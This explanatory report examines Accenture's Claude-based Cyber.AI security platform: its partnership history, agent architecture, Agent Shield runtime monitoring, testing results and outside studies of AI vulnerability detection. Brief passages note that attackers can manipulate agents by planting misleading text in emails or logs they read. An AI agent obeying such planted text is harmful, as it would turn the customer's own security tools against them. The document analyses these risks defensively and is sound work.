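# Cyber.AI, the Claude-based security offering from Accenture and Anthropic

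## What Accenture and Anthropic launched

Cyber.AI is a cybersecurity platform and service from Accenture, a consulting and technology company with close to 800,000 staff. It runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Accenture launched it on 25 March 2026 during RSA 2026, a large annual security conference in San Francisco. It is intended for security teams in large organisations, who find the weak points in their employer's systems, decide which ones matter, repair them and deal with attacks.

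AI agents do much of the work in Cyber.AI. An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and accounts. For example, an agent checking whether a former employee still has access might look up their leaving date in the staff directory, search a dozen systems for active accounts, and file a request to close any it finds.

In the launch release, Accenture (2026) described Claude as the platform's "reasoning engine", which pulls security data together and supports analysis and decisions. Accenture contributes a library of specialist agents, the governance controls and its staff, including more than 30,000 cybersecurity professionals. It uses the word "mission" for a security job that selected agents carry out. Damon McDougald, who leads Accenture's cybersecurity services, told AI Spectrum that Cyber.AI also uses Claude's reasoning to decide how and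 when to deploy particular agents. The release's headline presents the two companies as a team, but in the text Accenture calls Cyber.AI "an Accenture solution"; in effect, Accenture sells the product and Anthropic supplies the model inside it.

The agents also need supervision. They hold accounts and permissions, and an agent can do damage with them if it misreads its task or an attacker manipulates it. Agent Shield is the component of Cyber.AI for identifying, monitoring and limiting AI agents while they run. It is a little unclear how much of it existed at launch. Accenture wrote that Cyber.AI "includes" Agent Shield, but later in the same release wrote that Agent Shield "will deliver" identity controls, threat detection and runtime protection (checks that can detect or stop an action while a system is operating). The future tense may be just a press-release habit, but a buyer who wants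 those functions has reason to ask to see them working.

Accenture's argument for the product is based on speed. McDougald said at the launch that attackers were using AI to shorten their timelines from weeks to hours, while defenders still relied on controls built for human pace. The release also cites a World Economic Forum report, on which Accenture collaborated, in which nearly nine in ten organisations picked AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk. That figure measures what organisations worry about, not how often such attacks succeed.

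Accenture said it uses Cyber.AI in-house to cover 1,600 applications in its global IT systems. The other user in the release is an unnamed Fortune 500 agriculture company. Michael Moore, Anthropic's head of cybersecurity products, described the customers as "some of the world's most complex enterprises."

### The security work Cyber.AI is for

Accenture says Cyber.AI covers every stage of security work, from designing a system to responding to attacks on it. A hypothetical insurer whose customers file claims through a phone app can illustrate this work.

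The first stage is design, when the insurer decides what data the app will hold, how its parts will connect and who may reach them. The parts connect mostly through APIs, which are interfaces that let one program request data or actions from another. When a customer opens the app to see whether a claim has gone through, the app requests the claim's status from the insurer's server through an API. Attackers can send requests to APIs too, and large companies have a great many APIs. Accenture counted more than 500,000 in its own systems.

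Design also includes access rules. Identity and access management (IAM) covers the systems that control who or what may use which resources. At the insurer, IAM might let a claims handler open a file but stop her from approving a payment to herself. Software needs access rules too, because the program that sends out payments has its own account, which security people call a non-human identity.

Testing is the search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. For example, a server might not check whose insurance claim a customer is requesting, so changing one digit of the claim number returns a stranger's medical file. Anyone who notices can read all the other customers' files the same way. Testers look for such flaws by reading code, running automated scanners, or attacking the system with the owner's permission.

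No scanner is right every time, and it can be wrong in two ways. It can report problems that are not there, and it can miss problems that are. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. Recall is the share of real problems that are reported. If the insurer's app has 50 real vulnerabilities, and a scanner reports 40 problems of which 30 are real, then

- precision is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%
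- recall is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%.

Improving precision tends to reduce recall, and vice versa. A scanner that flags anything faintly suspicious will miss little, but it will bury the team in false alarms. Requiring overwhelming evidence avoids those false alarms but leaves more flaws undetected. Recall is also much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many real flaws a live system has. Testers get around this by planting flaws or using a practice system whose flaws they already know.

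The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts or vulnerabilities are real and which to handle first. The insurer would probably handle the claim-number flaw before a technically more severe one on a machine that nobody outside the building can reach. A long list of findings is of little use without good triage, which takes knowledge of the business as well as the software.

Remediation means removing a vulnerability or reducing the harm it could do. The insurer's programmers would add the missing check, test that the app still works, and release the new version. If that takes two weeks, they might block the suspicious requests in the meantime. Finishing a scan in an hour doesn't help the insurer's customers if the repair then waits three months.

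Detection and response deal with attacks on a system in use. Detection might mean noticing that one account has downloaded 4,000 claims at three in the morning. The team then responds by suspending the account, cutting off the affected server, working out what the intruder took and restoring service. Afterward, it applies what it learned to design and testing.

Accenture lists missions "from assessments and triage to remediation and transformation" but does not define transformation. The agriculture company used Cyber.AI to help move from one identity platform to another, so the term probably means larger changes to how an organisation runs its security.

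### The partnership behind the launch

The launch came three and a half months after a much broader deal. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic announced that approximately 30,000 Accenture professionals, about 4% of Accenture's workforce at the time, would receive training on Claude. Accenture gave the same figure in its own release, and it also appeared in press coverage such as BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). The figure was the number of people due to be trained, not the number who had completed training.

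The December figure of 30,000 counts staff who were to learn Claude, including engineers who work inside client companies. The "30,000+ cybersecurity professionals" in the March Cyber.AI release are Accenture's security workforce. Some people may belong to both groups, but neither company has said how many, so a buyer cannot assume that an Accenture security consultant has had the Claude training.

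Both companies called the December deal a "major expansion" of their partnership. They set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice with its own teams and sales effort. Accenture was to give tens of thousands of its developers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The first joint product was for chief information officers who wanted to expand AI-assisted software development and measure its value. The companies singled out finance, life sciences, healthcare and the public sector, but they did not announce a cybersecurity offering. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*, Accenture confirmed that the deal would last three years and declined to comment on the financial terms.

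Accenture has other AI suppliers. BNN Bloomberg noted that Accenture had announced a similar training deal with OpenAI a week earlier. In the company's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Julie Sweet lists Anthropic among its key emerging AI and data partners, along with OpenAI, Google's Gemini, Mistral AI and several others.

### Anthropic's name on the product page

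Accenture has since changed how it credits Cyber.AI. A copy of its public product page, *Give your security teams the intelligence to stay ahead of any threat*, saved on 10 August 2026, reads "Accenture launched Cyber.AI" and doesn't mention Anthropic or Claude. The page mentions Mythos, an Anthropic model, as proof of how easily AI can mount attacks, but doesn't identify it as Anthropic's.

In an earlier version, copied on 17 June 2026, Accenture described the platform as "powered by Anthropic" and credited both companies with the launch. That copy comes from an Accenture staging server, where web teams test pages, so it is weaker evidence of what the public saw that day. Accenture's page for Ireland, on the same server, still had the "powered by Anthropic" wording on 22 July. In the most recent copy, taken from the staging server on 6 September, Accenture again takes sole credit and no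 longer mentions Mythos.

The partnership continued after the change to the product page. On 12 August, two days after the date on the changed page, Accenture still said on its public page about working with Anthropic that both companies had launched Cyber.AI. On 18 September, the two companies announced a new agreement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, an Accenture business, will test the safety of Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

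The September agreement is unrelated to Cyber.AI. It is good evidence that the companies remain close, but it doesn't show which model Cyber.AI runs on today. On the product page, Accenture gave no reason for the new wording. The change could be branding, or Accenture could want the option of using other companies' models. A prospective customer can ask which models will handle its data and whether Accenture may change them during the contract.

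### What a customer would be buying

Companies buy security help in several forms, which differ in who does the work and who is responsible for it. With a software product, the customer licenses a program and its own staff run it. With a consulting service, the supplier's staff carry out a project of limited length, such as an assessment or an installation. With a managed service, the supplier runs the system or does the work month after month, usually to agreed standards.

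Accenture sells combinations of these, and it separates them more clearly in its listing for another AI security offering, the Secure AI Enclave Accelerator, on Amazon's cloud marketplace. The accelerator is a set of security controls for companies that build AI applications on Amazon's cloud. Accenture's consultants install the controls in the customer's own account as a fixed-scope project, then hand over the source code and documentation. The customer can also pay Accenture to operate the controls afterward as a managed service.

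Cyber.AI appears to be software that customers get through a consulting engagement, though public information does not make this clear. Accenture's product page describes it as a platform that connects to a customer's existing security tools. The page has no sign-up or trial account. It offers a 60-minute session for executives and says organisations can begin with a "readiness assessment" and go on to "predefined Cyber.AI offerings". Such assessments are consulting work, and in the launch release Accenture also presented the platform and its security staff as a pair. Accenture may well run Cyber.AI as a managed service for some customers, but it has not described such a service or published the contents of the predefined offerings.

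Accenture's accounts do not show how it charges for Cyber.AI. On the June 2026 earnings call, the company split its quarterly revenue of $18.7 billion into consulting ($9.3 billion) and managed services ($9.4 billion), with no separate line for software. Sweet said the company was moving in some areas towards income that does not depend on the number of staff it assigns. Her main example was the planned purchase of a majority stake in Dragos, whose platform protects industrial equipment. If Accenture takes the same approach with Cyber.AI, it might charge by the number of applications or missions instead of consultants' hours, but that is a guess.

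No public price for Cyber.AI has come to light. Neither the launch release nor the product page gives a contract length, minimum purchase, service guarantee or list of countries where it is sold. Custom quotes are normal for work of this size, and Accenture also uses them for the Secure AI Enclave Accelerator. Buyers therefore cannot compare Cyber.AI with a rival on cost before talking to Accenture's sales staff, and they should get separate quotes for the software, the consulting and any continuing service.

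## How Cyber.AI uses Claude and specialist agents

Cyber.AI works on top of a customer's existing security tools. A large company might use one product to list its computers, another to manage staff accounts, several to scan for vulnerabilities and others to monitor for attacks. McDougald said at an Accenture event in 2025 that every organisation has 90 to 100 or more such tools, run by different teams with different skills.

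Accenture and Anthropic have published the design only in outline, in several short descriptions. Put together, they give five steps:

1. The customer's existing tools supply data.
2. Cyber.AI links the data into one description of the customer's systems.
3. Claude reasons over that description to work out what needs doing.
4. Cyber.AI assigns agents from Accenture's library to a mission.
5. The results update the description, and the next round starts from there.

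### Linking the data

Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (2026) gives the clearest account of the second step. The platform connects "assets, identities, threats, and controls into a single operational model", a linked set of records (not an AI model) that Claude then reasons across. Assets are things like servers, applications and APIs. Identities are the accounts of people and software. Threats are the attacks a company might face, and controls are its protections, such as firewalls and login checks.

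Suppose a scanner finds a flaw in one of the insurer's servers and adds it to a list of thousands. The linked records might show that the server holds medical files, that a contractor who left in March can still log in to it, that criminals began using this flaw last week, and that a firewall blocks outside access to it. The first three facts make the flaw more urgent, and the fourth makes it less so. An analyst could reach the same view by checking four tools, but she couldn't do that for every flaw on the list.

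Every later step depends on how well Cyber.AI links records from different tools. One tool may record a server by name and another by network address, and if Cyber.AI fails to match them, Claude may treat the server as two machines. If a server is missing from all the tools, Claude can't reason about it. Neither Accenture nor Anthropic has explained how Cyber.AI matches records, where it keeps them or how often it refreshes them.

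Anthropic describes detection, prioritisation and remediation as a continuous loop. That should at least mean that a completed repair changes the records and therefore what Claude recommends next. It is less clear whether the agents improve with each round. McDougald told AI Spectrum that Accenture's agents are "refined through ongoing use", which could simply mean that programmers update them.

### Missions and the agent library

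The agents in the library belong to four areas, which Accenture calls identity security, cyber defence, secure digital core and cyber resiliency. Identity security concerns accounts and access. Accenture doesn't define the other three, but cyber defence probably means detecting and responding to attacks. "Digital core" is Accenture's usual term for a company's main technology systems, and resiliency normally means keeping a business running through an attack and restoring it afterward.

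According to McDougald's interview with AI Spectrum, Accenture based the agents on its work with clients in different industries, so that they reflect each industry's rules and typical threats. The customer's needs and the stage of the work determine which agents a mission uses.

Accenture's descriptions differ slightly on who chooses the agents. In the launch release, Accenture wrote that Cyber.AI "helps teams to identify and deploy the right agents", which sounds like software advising people. McDougald's account sounds more automatic, because the platform's reasoning determines how and when to deploy agents. Both could be true for different missions or customers.

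Accenture hasn't published a list of the agents or said how many there are. It also hasn't said whether each agent runs on Claude or Claude only coordinates them. Some may be ordinary programs that always perform the same check, which would make them cheaper to run and easier to test.

In May 2026, Accenture invested in XBOW, whose software carries out security tests on its own. Accenture announced that XBOW "will be integrated" into Cyber.AI but gave no date. The software maps an application, probes it for vulnerabilities and then tries to exploit them, sometimes through several linked steps. If an attack works, the customer gets evidence that the flaw is real.

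### The 2025 design

Accenture has published more technical detail about an earlier system. At the company's Security Innovation Day in 2025, McDougald presented what he called a "very high-level architecture" for security agents, some of it built and some still in progress, and Accenture published a transcript. The talk predates Cyber.AI, and nobody in it uses that name. Cyber.AI probably grew out of this design, since the same executive presents both and both coordinate agents across existing tools, but Accenture may have replaced any part of the design since.

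The 2025 system ran on AI Refinery, Accenture's platform for building AI agents, which in turn ran on technology from the chipmaker NVIDIA. McDougald said the aim was "not replacing security software at all" but joining up the work that falls between products. The design had three layers:

- The composer layer created workflows by combining agents, some from Accenture and some from its partners.
- The integration layer connected the agents to tools and data.
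- The "brain" layer held Accenture's knowledge of security and of particular industries.

McDougald said the brain layer made the agents "smart from the beginning", but he didn't say what form the knowledge took. It could be written guidance that a model looks up, or extra training that changes the model itself. This matters to customers because people can read and correct written guidance but can't easily inspect what a model has learned in training.

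Two protocols, or shared sets of rules for communication, did much of the connecting. The first was Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different makers find each other and work together. Accenture had worked on it with Google, and it was about two weeks old at the time of the talk. In Accenture's transcript, McDougald describes it roughly as follows:

1. An agent's maker publishes an "agent card" that states what the agent can do.
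2. The card gives an address where another agent can prove its identity, using a common login standard called OAuth.
3. The second agent receives a bearer token, a digital pass that it shows with each request.
4. The two agents exchange messages, which they can encrypt.

At the insurer, a coordinating agent might search the cards for an agent that offers API testing, obtain a token and send that agent the job. The card lists what the agent can do, but someone still has to check that the agent does it well. Bearer tokens also need protection, because anyone who copies one can generally use it until it expires.

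The second was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A connects agents to other agents. McDougald said MCP lets agents make requests in something close to plain English, without knowing a tool's API or database commands. A program called an MCP server offers the agent a list of actions, such as "find all accounts belonging to this person". The agent picks an action and fills in the name, and the server turns this into the command the tool needs.

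This saves a company with a hundred tools a lot of work, because its programmers don't have to write a separate connection between every agent and every tool. It also means a badly worded description can lead an agent to pick the wrong action. Accenture mentions neither protocol in the Cyber.AI launch release or on the product page, so their use in the current platform is unconfirmed.

### Fixed playbooks and model-chosen steps

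Traditional security automation follows playbooks, which are sequences of steps written in advance. For example, the insurer's playbook for any account that logs in from two countries within an hour might be to suspend the account, email the employee's manager and open a ticket. The software does this every time. The security team can test the playbook before using it, and an auditor can read it.

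A playbook only covers what its writer thought of. It locks the employee out even if she is working through the insurer's own network link in another country. A model that chooses the next step could look up the second address, find that it belongs to the insurer and leave her account unlocked. If the address belonged to a stranger, the model could check what the account had opened and whether anyone else had logged in from the same place. It could also investigate an attack that no playbook covers.

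However, the team can no longer predict exactly what will happen. A model may handle the same alert differently on two days, because its answers vary or because Anthropic or Accenture has changed something. Testers can't try every path because nobody has written the paths down. Attackers also have a new method, which is to plant misleading text in an email or log that the model will read. These risks make limits on what agents may do, such as those intended for Agent Shield, more important.

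McDougald told AI Spectrum that Cyber.AI doesn't rely "solely" on predefined rules or playbooks, so it may still use some. It would be sensible to let the model investigate freely but keep fixed rules for actions that could do serious damage, like shutting down a server. Accenture hasn't said which of Cyber.AI's actions follow fixed rules.

### An illustration: a flaw in a payment API

The following invented example shows how a mission could run under the published design. Accenture has not described a real case in this detail.

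The insurer's payment API pays customers for approved claims. It has a flaw that makes it pay twice if the same request arrives twice. This could happen by accident when a phone loses its connection and the app resends the request. A dishonest customer could also send the request twice on purpose.

| Step | Input | Output | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The API's code and a test copy of the payment system | A report that a repeated request pays a claim twice, with two test payments as evidence | The test copy lacks a duplicate check that the bank runs on real payments, so the flaw is a false alarm |
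| Triage | The report, and records of who can reach the API and how much money it handles | A high priority and a team to make the repair | An old record lists the API as internal, so the flaw gets a low priority |
| Proposed fix | The report and the code | A code change that gives each payment a reference and refuses any repeat | The change uses the claim number as the reference, which blocks the second instalment of a claim paid in two parts |
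| Human approval | The code change, the evidence and a summary | An engineer's decision to accept, alter or reject the change | The engineer trusts a confident summary and doesn't read the code |
| Retest | The changed API on the test copy, and the original attack | A result showing that the API refuses the repeat and still makes normal payments | The test sends the requests a minute apart, and misses that two sent at the same instant both go through |
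| Record | The earlier results and the details of the release | A closed ticket and updated records for the next round | The record shows the fix on all four payment servers when it reached only three |

Later steps can catch some of these errors. For example, the retest would expose the blocked instalments if it included a claim paid in two parts. The triage error is harder to catch because a flaw given low priority may wait months before anyone looks at it again.

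The same weakness affects an AI tool that Accenture used on its own websites in 2025. Accenture's developers were putting so many sites on the public internet that its security team struggled to keep up. In Accenture's transcript, Kris Burkhardt, whose team did this work, says a person needed 15 to 20 minutes to judge whether a site was high-risk, while the AI needed less than a minute. People then reviewed the sites the AI marked as high-risk. This is a good use of their time, but nobody reviews a dangerous site that the AI marks as safe. Burkhardt says the AI had a "much better hit ratio" but gives no figure.

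Small error rates also compound over a mission. If each of the six steps is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step catches them, all six steps go right in only about 74% of missions (0.95⁶). Real missions won't follow this formula exactly, but it shows why checks between steps are worthwhile.

The human approval in the table is an assumption. On the product page, Accenture describes "recommendations" and showing teams which actions to take, which suggests that staff decide. But McDougald told AI Spectrum that Cyber.AI lets organisations "execute response actions" more quickly. Neither company has published a list of the actions that need human approval.

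### The "anti-hallucination safeguards"

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. In security work, a model might report a vulnerability that doesn't exist, list a server the company doesn't own or suggest a command that the company's firewall won't accept. IBM's *AI hallucinations can pose a risk to your cybersecurity* describes how false alarms make staff lose trust in the tool and may cause them to overlook a real attack while they investigate a false one.

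Accenture promises on the product page that "every recommendation is backed by anti-hallucination safeguards". It doesn't say there what the safeguards are, how often they fail or who has tested them, and the launch release doesn't mention them. McDougald came closest to an explanation when he told AI Spectrum that Cyber.AI includes "validation, testing, and assurance processes" and controls over the use of data and models, but that could describe almost any business software. He also mentioned Claude's built-in safety guardrails, but such guardrails usually aim to prevent harmful behaviour rather than factual errors.

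Several kinds of check could reasonably carry the name, and they differ a lot in strength:

- An ordinary program could confirm that every server and account in a recommendation exists in the customer's records. This is cheap and reliable, but it won't notice bad advice about a real server.
- The platform could link each statement to the log entry or line of code behind it. That helps if staff have time to follow the links.
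- A second AI model could review the first one's work. It may make the same mistakes, especially if both are copies of the same model.
- A testing tool could carry out the attack in a safe setting. This is strong evidence that a vulnerability is real, and XBOW's software works this way.

Wiz, another security company that builds on Claude, uses this last kind of check. Anthropic reports that Wiz's testing agent finds thousands of serious vulnerabilities a week, proves that an attacker could exploit each one, and produces no false positives. Anthropic does not give a false-positive rate for Cyber.AI.

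Even good safeguards of this sort would mostly improve precision, not recall. IBM also counts missed threats among the harms of hallucination, but a check on recommendations can't catch them because a missed threat produces no recommendation.

EY's *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments* (2026) notes that clients and regulators now demand safeguards that suppliers can demonstrate. A useful demonstration for Cyber.AI would name the checks and compare the rate of false recommendations with and without them.

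### Which Claude model Cyber.AI uses

In the most recent public statement about the model, on 21 May 2026, Anthropic said Cyber.AI uses Claude Opus to reason across its linked records. Anthropic didn't say which of the several Opus versions Accenture was using. At the launch in March, Accenture had said only "Claude", and its page about its work with Anthropic doesn't name a model either.

Cyber.AI may well still run on Opus, but the missing credit on the product page and Accenture's access to OpenAI's models both give reason for doubt. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), published on 10 August, lists Accenture among the security partners that can use OpenAI's specialised cyber models in their products and services. It quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads Accenture's cybersecurity business, on combining the models with Accenture's expertise and managed services.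 Neither he nor OpenAI mentions Cyber.AI, so Accenture has an alternative but may not have switched to it. Switching might be fairly easy if Cyber.AI kept the 2025 design, which McDougald said could "use whatever model".

What a customer gets depends partly on which Claude model the platform uses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* examines two that Anthropic introduced in June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is public and has more safeguards, while Mythos 5 is restricted to approved users. Fable 5's safeguards can block a question about cybersecurity and send it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a security platform running on Fable 5 might get some of its answers from the older model. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions across all types of users, but a platform that asks about vulnerabilities all day could trigger the safeguards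 much more often.

Forrester also lists a mandatory 30-day retention period for all traffic to the new models. A Cyber.AI customer's traffic could include descriptions of vulnerabilities the customer hasn't yet fixed.

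## Testing applications and fixing vulnerabilities

Accenture has published more figures about application testing than about any other use of Cyber.AI. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which kind of testing Accenture did, because companies test applications in two very different ways.

### Reading code and testing running software

Source-code analysis, also called static application security testing (SAST), examines a program without running it. A SAST tool looks for mistakes in the code, such as a place where text typed by a customer goes straight into a database command. It can cover code that customers rarely use, and it points the programmer to the faulty line. But the code doesn't show everything about how a company has set up its live systems. At the insurer, a SAST tool might report a flaw on a page that nobody outside can reach, and miss that an engineer has left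 the claims database open to the internet.

Dynamic application security testing (DAST) works on a running copy of the application. The tool sends it requests, many of them deliberately malformed, and examines the responses. This can show that a flaw is real, but only in the parts of the application that the tool reaches.

Microsoft's *Scaling Dynamic Application Security Testing (DAST)* explains why large companies find SAST much easier to automate than DAST. A security team can add a SAST tool to the company's build system without extra work for the programmers. A DAST tool needs two things for every service it tests.

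To test an API, a tool needs a list of what the service can do. It can explore an ordinary website by following links, but an API has none. An insurer's phone app, for example, has the addresses for viewing a claim or uploading a photo built into it, while a tool that knows only the server's main address will get an error. The tool also needs a way to log in. Creating a test account for each service takes a lot of work, but a single account for the whole company would give anyone who stole it access to everything.

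Microsoft considered recording the traffic to an API, which produces a list of its functions automatically but leaves out any that nobody used during the recording. It also had a language model work out the list from source code, and the results were promising but varied between runs. It chose instead to build a program that runs inside test copies of its services, reads the list from the server's memory and lets the scanner past the login. Microsoft can do this across thousands of services because it owns the platforms they run on. A company with a mixture of older and acquired systems would find it harder.

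### How Claude Security scans code

Anthropic sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, and has published far more about how it works than Accenture has about Cyber.AI. Claude Security is a good guide to what Claude can do with code, but Cyber.AI may work differently. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) lists Accenture among the firms that help customers deploy security products built on Claude, but does not say that Claude Security is part of Cyber.AI. Claude Security's terms also limit customers to scanning code they own, so Accenture would need some other arrangement to run it on a client's code.

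Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes the version released in October 2026. The customer connects up to eight code repositories. Claude reads them and writes a threat model, a description of who might attack the software and what they could reach. The customer's team can correct the threat model and add facts that aren't in the code, such as which services face the internet.

Claude then traces how data moves through the program. For the claim-number flaw, it could start where the insurer's server receives a claim number from the phone app and follow it through each file to the database. The program should check somewhere along that path that the claim belongs to the logged-in customer. Scanners that search for known bad patterns have trouble finding this kind of flaw because every line looks normal and the problem is a missing check.

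Next, Claude re-examines each finding to remove false alarms, and uses the threat model to rate the severity of the rest. A flaw is critical if anyone on the network can use it to both read and change data without logging in. The claim-number flaw would probably be rated high rather than critical, because the attacker needs a customer account and can only read files. When the code changes, Claude scans the changes, marks findings as fixed if the flaw has been repaired, and reopens them if it comes back.

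Anthropic describes patching in most detail for the plugin version, which customers run in their own copy of Claude Code. One agent writes the patch in a scratch copy of the code. A second agent reads the change and runs the project's tests, if it has any. The customer receives the patch only if the second agent can vouch that it fixes the flaw, adds no new one and leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged. Otherwise the customer gets a note explaining the problem. The plugin never applies a patch by itself.

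The design is sensible but has limits. Anthropic describes Claude reading code, not attacking a running copy of it, so the findings are based on reasoning rather than a demonstrated attack. Two scans of the same code can also give different results, so a scan that finds nothing may have missed a vulnerability that another scan would catch. The ratings depend on the threat model. Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026) quotes Nathan Hunstad, a security director at the compliance company Vanta, who said the findings matched his team's priorities once it had written its own risk policy into the threat model.

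According to KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026), Anthropic says that thousands of organisations have found over a million vulnerabilities with the scanner since April. The figure doesn't show how many of those vulnerabilities have been fixed.

### Accenture's results on its own systems

In the launch release, Accenture reported these changes across its 1,600 applications and more than 500,000 APIs:

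| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scan turnaround | 3–5 days | Under 1 hour |
| Security testing coverage | About 10% | Over 80% |
| Service delivery | Not given | 35% better |
| Backlog of critical vulnerabilities | Not given | A "dramatic reduction" |

Three to five days is 72 to 120 hours, so a scan that takes under an hour is at least 72 to 120 times faster in elapsed time. The speedup may not be much greater than that, because the product page gives the new time as "just under an hour".

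Elapsed time includes any wait for a tester. If a programmer used to wait four days for one to become free and the scan itself took 50 minutes, starting scans automatically would produce the whole improvement without making the scan any faster. The programmer would still benefit, but from ordinary automation rather than Claude's reasoning. Accenture also hasn't said whether the new scans are as thorough as the old ones.

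Coverage rose about eightfold, but Accenture doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If it counted applications, coverage went from about 160 to over 1,280, leaving up to 320 untested. If it counted APIs, coverage went from about 50,000 to over 400,000, leaving up to 100,000 untested. The two percentages could differ widely. Accenture has more than 300 APIs for every application on its list, and if a few large applications contain most of them, testing those few would cover most of the APIs but only a small share of the applications. It is also unclear how recent or thorough a test must be to count.

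The 35% figure is the vaguest. Accenture describes it as an improvement in "service delivery" in the release and in "service efficiency" on the product page. It could mean that staff complete 35% more jobs in the same hours, which would cut the time per job by about 26% (1 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.74), or that each job takes 35% less time, which would let staff complete about 54% more jobs (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

Accenture gives no dates for these results. It says the better service delivery contributed to "consistent year-over-year cost reductions", which sounds like at least two years of results. Some of the improvement may come from earlier tools, or from a much earlier version of Cyber.AI than the one launched in March 2026. Accenture also gives no comparison group, such as similar applications that stayed on the old process, so outsiders can't tell how much would have improved anyway.

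Accenture also hasn't published the tests' precision or recall, the severity of the flaws they found, or how long repairs took. A scanner could cover the same 80% of applications at the same speed and still miss most of their flaws.

Accenture gave no figure for the smaller backlog, which would otherwise be the best evidence of lower risk. The decrease is also slightly surprising, because testing eight times as much software should turn up more flaws. Perhaps repairs sped up, the newly tested software had few critical flaws, or triage removed many entries as false alarms or less serious problems. A client would want to know which of these explanations is correct.

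In May 2026, Anthropic repeated the coverage and turnaround figures without adding new evidence, and wrote that they "underpin what Cyber.AI now delivers to clients". Accenture's product page presents its own results as promises to customers, under headings like "Cut scan times to <1 hour" and "Increase testing coverage to 80%". It also lists Accenture's 1,600 applications as part of what the customer gets. A client's gains would depend on where it started. For example, a client that already tests 60% of its applications would increase its coverage by a third, rather than eightfold, if it reached 80%.

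### Other tools on the same systems

Besides using Cyber.AI, Accenture improved its security with help from Synack, whose vetted researchers continuously attack clients' systems with permission. According to a case study Synack published in 2026, Accenture used the researchers' findings to build tools that almost eliminated entire classes of vulnerability over six years. For example, after the researchers found items deep inside web applications that anyone could open without logging in, Accenture built automated scanners called PenBots to look for the same mistake everywhere. Accenture also set a seven-day target for fixing its most critical flaws, though the case study doesn't include how often it meets the target.

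Accenture also uses Cortex Xpanse, a product that searches the internet for systems a company has left exposed. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Accenture secures rapid growth with Cortex Xpanse*, Xpanse found 850 exposures in one year that Accenture's vulnerability scanners had missed. Accenture buys 30 to 40 companies a year, and the coverage figure leaves out any application that nobody has added to the list. Finding forgotten applications can therefore lower the coverage percentage even as it makes the company safer.

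These accounts come from suppliers who each want credit for Accenture's progress, and the periods and work they describe may overlap with the Cyber.AI deployment. Because Cyber.AI sits on top of existing tools, its coverage figure could include scans that PenBots or other products carry out.

The turnaround figure is probably the easiest to credit to Cyber.AI, as long as it compares similar scans before and after. The backlog is the hardest, because Synack's researchers, the PenBots and the seven-day target all affect it. Accenture could settle much of this by publishing monthly figures and the date it introduced each tool.

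### How many flaws AI finds

Independent studies show roughly what to expect from AI models in this kind of work, but none of them tested Cyber.AI, so they can't supply the information missing from Accenture's figures.

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Airbnb security engineers Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on flaws that the company had already found and fixed. In one task, an AI agent reviewed a code change that had introduced a flaw. In the other, it searched a repository as it stood just before the flaw was fixed. The agent wasn't told which flaw to find, or whether there was one. A second AI agent then judged whether acting on the first agent's findings would have largely solved the known problem.

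| Model | Flaws found in code changes | Flaws found in repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 49 (61%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 35 of 49 (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 18 of 49 (37%) |

These results measure recall on real flaws, and Accenture hasn't provided such measurements. The samples are small, and each result comes from a single run. After correction for the number of comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on code changes is statistically significant. GPT-5.5 also judged the findings, so it may have favoured its own.

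Opus 4.7's score is relevant because Claude Security used that model when its public beta began in April. On 12 of the 40 code changes, Opus opened no other files and reported no problems. Its instructions for that task were to report only new problems and to prefer missing a theoretical issue over raising a false alarm. On the repository task, where its instructions were to do a full audit, Opus searched much more thoroughly and found about twice the share of flaws. A good model therefore doesn't guarantee a good product, but Claude Security's many checking steps might get much better results from the same model, and so might Accenture's agents.

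All three models tended to miss mistakes in business logic, where the code does what the programmer wrote but harms the company. The double payment in the insurer's API is probably one such mistake. They also tended to miss known flaws in outside software that an application relies on. A conventional scanner can find these by checking version numbers against a public list.

The study did not measure precision, and other evidence on precision is less encouraging. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested AI-based and traditional detectors on large software projects, then used OpenAI's Codex to assess a sample of 6,442 reports. The AI-based detectors had high rates of false reports. Traditional tools often produced many more warnings, most of which were also false.

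Adding more AI reviewers doesn't always prevent false findings. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them told to argue against the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a flaw that did not exist. A single practical test disproved it. Cyber.AI's planned integration with XBOW's attack-testing software could be valuable because it could provide such tests.

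These results probably understate what the best models can do now, because models have improved quickly. Since Opus 4.7, Anthropic has released Opus 5.5 and its more powerful Mythos models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

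### When repairs can't keep up

Finding more flaws reduces risk only if someone fixes them. Suppose the insurer's programmers can fix 20 flaws a week. Its old scanner found 15 confirmed flaws a week, so they had no backlog. If a new AI scanner finds 50 a week, the backlog will grow by 30 a week, reaching 1,560 after a year.

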